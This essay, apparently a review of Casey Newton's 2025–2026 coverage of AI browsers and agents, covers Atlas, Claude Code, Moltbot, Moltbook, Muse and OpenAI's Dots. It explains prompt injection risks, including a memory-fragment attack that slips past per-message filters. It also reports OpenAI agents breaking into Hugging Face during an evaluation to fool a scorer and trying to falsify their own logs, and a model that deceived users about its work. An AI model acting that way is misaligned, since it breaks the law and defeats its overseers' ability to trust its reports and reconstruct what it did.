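Earlier in 2025, in Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin*, Newton described a surprising wave of investment in new web browsers. Opera, Perplexity and the Browser Company were each working on one, even as AI-written answers were keeping people from visiting websites. OpenAI joined them on 21 October with ChatGPT Atlas, a Mac browser built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome. Atlas put ChatGPT beside every page and could remember what the user had read. It also included an agent that could take over the browser.

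Atlas was close to what Newton had meant in January by "your browser". Users could import their bookmarks and settings, and the agent could work on their usual sites once they had logged in. Newton tried the browser for a few hours and reserved judgement on most of it, since he thinks release day is the worst time to review an AI product. But he criticized the agent, writing in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* that it would do things "with excruciating slowness, and probably not to your specifications". His example was shopping on Instacart, which OpenAI was still suggesting as a task for its agent.

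Better access to the user's accounts hadn't fixed the agent's speed or judgement. Newton complained that AI companies seemed to think people used browsers only to book holidays and order groceries, and wanted an agent to do it "worse and more slowly than the user could do it themselves". On Hard Fork's *Celebrities Fight Sora + Amazon’s Secret Automation Plans + ChatGPT Gets a Browser* (2025), the hosts thought summarising pages was more useful than the agent. One of them couldn't open YouTube in Atlas and ran into CAPTCHAs on Reddit. Both sites had also been off limits to Operator.

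Newton also called Atlas "a security nightmare", relying largely on Willison, who had complained that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user watching the agent's every move. Newton added that Anthropic asked the same of users of Claude for Chrome, its own browser agent. It is to his credit that he criticised both companies, given his tie to Anthropic. The next day OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a long explanation. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, said it gave the most detail he had yet seen on the subject.

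The podcast advised listeners to treat AI browsers as experiments and not to let them log in to websites, use bank accounts or buy things.

Newton had predicted a browser war, but he thought none of the many AI browsers was having much effect on Chrome yet. He called Atlas a "half-step" towards a good product and expected its agent to need at least a few more model upgrades. Ars Technica's testers were also dissatisfied, because automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), OpenAI said it had solved this in July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, which could continue a project for hours. Newton had also wanted an agent that "doesn't accidentally give away all your banking information". Longer runs don't prevent that, and they give an agent more time to come across a page designed to trick it.

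## Moltbot and the agents of 2026

In January 2026, less than three months after he complained about the agent in Atlas, Newton found an agent he liked, Anthropic's Claude Code. It takes typed instructions in a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. It reads and writes files and runs programs directly, so for most jobs it doesn't need to find buttons on a screen. Newton's boyfriend, who works at Anthropic, had installed it on his computer over the holidays.

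### What Newton built with Claude Code

In Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, Newton describes asking Claude Code for a bold, slightly dramatic personal website with hints of pixel art. He had a working prototype within a couple of minutes. Over the next hour he asked for changes in plain English, including an animated loading screen and sections that pull in his latest columns and podcast episodes. He published the site for free and cancelled the service that had been charging him almost $200 a year for a static page. In early 2025, Roose used AI to build Newton an app for maintaining a hot tub, but Newton gave up on it after a few days.

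A week later, Newton had a searchable archive of his own writing, which he had wanted for nearly five years. According to Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, Claude exported 818 editions of the newsletter into a folder of text files and connected itself to them in less than half an hour. Newton could then ask when he had last written about a subject and get an answer based on his own columns.

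He could easily check both results. He could see whether the website looked right, though he had to stay at the keyboard to fix it because Claude regularly made strange choices and outright errors. He could check the archive result by reading the old column.

It also helped that most of the work involved files on his own machine. When Claude had to work in his browser, it slowed down and asked for permission at every step. The website took about an hour, but adding a blog, which required using several online services, took half a day.

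Newton realised that the column might look like flattery of his boyfriend's employer. He told readers to substitute OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity if they preferred, since he thought both could build software of similar quality.

### A week with Moltbot

Later that month, Federico Viticci of MacStories published an enthusiastic article about Clawdbot, a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Viticci talked to it through voice notes and the messaging app Telegram. He had it build a virtual remote control for his television and replace automations he used to pay for. He wondered why anyone would still buy small utility apps if an assistant could make them on request.

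Newton had been wondering the same thing about Claude Code. In Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, he admits that he will give a promising new tool his entire inbox and calendar "at the drop of a hat", even though productivity tools typically take more of his time than they save. He installed Clawdbot on a Saturday. Its only developer, Peter Steinberger, soon renamed it Moltbot at Anthropic's request, and within days it became OpenClaw.

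Moltbot relies on an outside language model, which the user connects from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Newton connected it to all three. It resembled Claude Code in many ways, but he liked three differences. It kept its memory, scripts and other tools on his laptop, although his messages still went to the AI companies. He could add it to a messaging app and write to it from his phone. It also kept daily notes on their conversations and loaded them later, whereas Claude Code lost much of the context from earlier sessions. When he wanted to change something he had built the day before, Moltbot could find it.

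Within about ten minutes he had connected an email account, his calendar and several apps for notes and tasks. Enthusiasts online were promising that the software would work around the clock as an employee, and some bought Mac minis to run it continuously. By the end of the weekend, Best Buy had sold out of them in San Francisco.

Newton wanted a personal morning briefing. When he typed "good morning", Moltbot was supposed to tell him the weather, the emails he should answer, the day's appointments and his overdue tasks. It was also supposed to list professional wrestling broadcasts, new episodes of *RuPaul's Drag Race*, and the week's films, each with its stars and a one-sentence synopsis.

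Newton said on Hard Fork's *Tech Grapples With ICE + Casey Tries Clawdbot* (2026) that the briefing worked about 70% of the time after several days of adjustments. He tried to show it to Roose during the recording, but after a very long wait he had to tell listeners that it didn't work. He said he had no idea what was going on underneath, "and I never will," but guessed that running it several times that morning had broken it.

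The briefing could have a 70% success rate even if every part of it was fairly reliable. It had seven parts, and if each one worked 95% of the time and failed independently, all seven would work on about 70% of mornings (0.95 to the 7th power). This is only an illustration, since Newton didn't say which parts failed, but it shows why connecting more services can make an assistant more personal but less dependable.

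The briefing was also a harder job than the website. Moltbot had to succeed every morning, using email and other services that neither it nor Newton controlled, while Claude Code had to produce a good page only once, with Newton there to correct it. Since Moltbot could also use Anthropic's models, the difference probably had more to do with the job and the surrounding software than with the model's intelligence. On the podcast, Newton said Claude Code had reached the point where it would basically just work. That was a little generous, given the errors he had reported in his column, but he could see and fix them.

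By the end of the week Newton had uninstalled Moltbot because of the specific ways the briefing broke. He was also disappointed that the software let him do so little that was new. He said a person could spend hours connecting services and feel productive, then realise the next day that they had a very complicated widget for telling them the weather.

The security risks were also unresolved. Newton had switched off the Telegram connection because someone who broke into his Telegram account might have been able to take over his computer. This removed one way to reach Moltbot from his phone, and phone access had been part of its appeal. He said he had connected only services that weren't "life or death" for him, but these included his email, which can give an attacker a way into other accounts. He told listeners not to copy him, and to put such an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment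 with few tools and no access to a bank account.

Newton still thought Moltbot offered a compelling vision of the future, in which people ask a "genie" in the computer for what they want instead of opening an app. He joked that he could imagine a good version of Apple's Siri in 2036, and Roose thought it might come sooner. Newton said that things that barely work in January might be "pretty fricking good by November".

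### Five views of Moltbook

While Newton was giving up on Moltbot, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht was building Moltbook, a social network for agents like it. The site looked like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents were supposed to post. Five days after Schlicht began, Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents, which had posted more than 124,000 times. By those figures, more than nine in ten agents had never posted.

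In Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Newton concluded that the software behind Moltbook was unsafe without serious technical expertise and oversight, and that its promise of an agent working around the clock had "turned out to be a mirage". He then suggested thinking of Moltbook as a security nightmare, a confirmation of known bot behaviour, the dawn of an agent economy, a high-speed rerun of content moderation, and a preview of a science-fiction future.

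His security argument started from Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent can read private data, take in material from strangers, and send messages out. Moltbot could do all three, and Moltbook gave it a steady supply of posts by strangers.

The security company Palo Alto Networks added lasting memory, which had attracted Newton to Moltbot, to the list. An attacker could send an agent harmless-looking fragments on different days, and the agent would save them in its notes. The fragments could later combine into a working instruction. A filter that checked each message separately might not detect the attack.

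Moltbook also had a more ordinary security failure. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a badly configured database that exposed 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. Some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts in plain text. Schlicht had built the site by describing to an AI what he wanted, much as Newton had built his. Newton wasn't sure it mattered that he couldn't understand his site's code. It probably doesn't for a personal home page, but a service that holds other people's credentials needs someone who can check how it stores them.

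Moltbook was less novel as a display of bots talking to each other. In Smallville, a 2023 project by researchers at Stanford and Google, 25 agents played characters in a virtual town and some social dynamics emerged. A year later, bots in a project called Act I attempted a revolution, backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. Newton thought such behaviour could reveal how well bots were aligned with human values, though he didn't think it showed that they were conscious.

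The evidence from Moltbook was hard to interpret, because people could post there too, or fake a screenshot. Two widely shared posts were fake. One showed an agent publishing its owner's credit card details, and the other showed a test that required 10,000 clicks in under a second to prove that the user was a bot. The writer Scott Alexander provided better evidence when he connected his own agent and found that its posts resembled the others. Newton concluded that much of Moltbook was machine-generated, though nobody could be sure about any single post.

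Newton, who had covered content moderation for years, noticed that Moltbook tried to keep out people rather than bots, the reverse of other social networks. It still had spam, cryptocurrency hucksters running coordinated campaigns, and no reliable way of checking who was posting. He said it also gave attackers an open channel for putting malware on users' devices, which no mainstream network had done.

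He was more tentative about the agent economy. Agents were swapping instructions, and one had reportedly negotiated a car purchase. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined them trading cryptocurrency and paying people to do tasks. On Hard Fork's *Moltbook Mania Explained* (2026), Newton mentioned reports that a few agents already had cryptocurrency to spend. He wasn't certain the reports were true, but he expected people to try it anyway. He thought that agents making purchases would greatly speed up the transformation of online commerce and journalism. Roose suggested that websites could respond by requiring proof that a visitor is human, or that people could leave the open internet to the agents and build a separate one for themselves.

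Newton didn't expect Moltbook to last, but he suspected that much of what he saw there would return as agents improved. He advised people to keep OpenClaw off any computer holding personal data they cared about.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

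Newton had written about the attack several times, and METR's findings led him to correct himself in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026). He had believed the agents were after the answers to the test, but they had already found a way to work out any answer. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had reached it in the intended way, though it never did, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool that scorer.

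He was perhaps most worried that agents had repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their own actions to make it look as if they had worked honestly. Most of these attempts failed, but he wrote that if later agents succeed, people may find it difficult or even impossible to reconstruct such an incident. METR's investigators had used another AI model to read thousands of pages of transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

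Newton credited OpenAI with publishing details and letting in outside researchers when no law required it, but he thought the safety changes it had announced were the least it could do. He also suggested that the public might listen to people in the industry who were asking for a slowdown. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further, writing that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Readers can take the falsified logs seriously without accepting her judgement about where such behaviour might lead.

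False records are also a problem for people who use agents at home or at work. Newton could see that his briefing had broken, but someone who leaves an agent alone for an hour depends on its report of what it did. In late September, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done.

### Muse and Dots

By then consumer agents were fashionable again. Meta had launched Muse, which Newton described as a more consumer-friendly version of OpenClaw. It could fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills for people who connected their accounts. In the subtitle of *Muse is having a moment* (2026), he asked whether consumer agents were the future or a mirage. He had used the word "mirage" for Moltbot's promise in February.

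Two days later, in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (2026), he accepted that Muse could do impressive work but found it "tiresome to manage agents over a long period". They constantly needed new tasks, and he had to approve their actions and review the results. To him they felt more like interns than coworkers. He could imagine managers trying such a product, but had more trouble imagining it spreading quickly among everyone else.

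He had also seen earlier enthusiasm for bots fade. In 2016, Facebook opened Messenger to bots that sold flowers and delivered headlines, and within about two years it was winding the project down. Now Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was calling Muse the centrepiece of the company's vision less than a month after its release. The Information had reported that Muse gained more than 500,000 users in its first week, while Meta's social network Threads had reached 100 million in five days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since joining a social network takes much less trust than giving an agent access to a bank account.

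Muse soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States, however, as Azhar (2026) noted in *Your agent, whose interests?*. Many people were curious enough to download it, but Newton's complaint was about what happens after weeks of use. The blogger Nick Heer's more basic objection, in *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’* (2026), was that software could do very little on his to-do list, which consisted of things like watering plants and repairing the house. He also pointed out that automatic bill payment has existed for decades.

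Newton's own to-do list was very different, as he and Roose had just founded a podcast company, which brought unfamiliar paperwork every week, such as a budget or a profit-sharing plan. On 29 September he tried Dots, OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT subscribers. Users can give their assistant a name and a cartoon body, and Newton made his a blue cloud with googly eyes and a bow tie and called it Kicker. He gave it work while he wrote his column.

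Kicker turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about the company's holiday policy, and answered questions from his bookkeeper. The hardest task was an insurance broker's form, with questions such as how many floors the company's new office building had and whether it had sprinklers. Kicker found the lease, looked at city websites and budget documents, and asked Newton follow-up questions. It answered all but two of the broker's questions. It then used the transcript of a team meeting to draft the next day's agenda and, with Newton's permission, emailed his speaking agent about a possible scheduling conflict.

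Newton said he was more impressed with Dots than with any of the other new agents he discussed, including Muse and Town, a work assistant he had been using since the summer. He estimated that with roughly 15 minutes of his effort, Kicker had done work that would have taken him about two hours, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Operator, by contrast, had only slowed down his grocery order.

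The tasks suited an agent unusually well. Much of the information was already in Newton's documents, and he could read a draft before it went to the lawyer. He was also at his desk to answer questions, as he had been when he built the website with Claude Code. But he had received access only a couple of hours before writing, too soon to learn whether an answer on an insurance form was wrong. Moltbot had also impressed him most at the start, and he later called its easy setup the high point of his time with it. An afternoon with Kicker was too short to test his complaint from the previous week that managing agents becomes tiresome over time.

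Other people's experience also suggests that agents can leave plenty of work for humans. Newton's 2026 productivity coverage included an interview with Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media and software company Every, about doubling its headcount "while automating everything".

Newton thought Dots had real benefits and posed real risks to privacy, security and safety. He expected the company that managed those risks best to have a big business, though it would still have to decide who the product was for. Evans called the messages in OpenAI's launch video "rather confused" because they mixed jobs for software engineers with wedding planning, and Newton thought nobody had yet worked out how to position agents between consumers and businesses.
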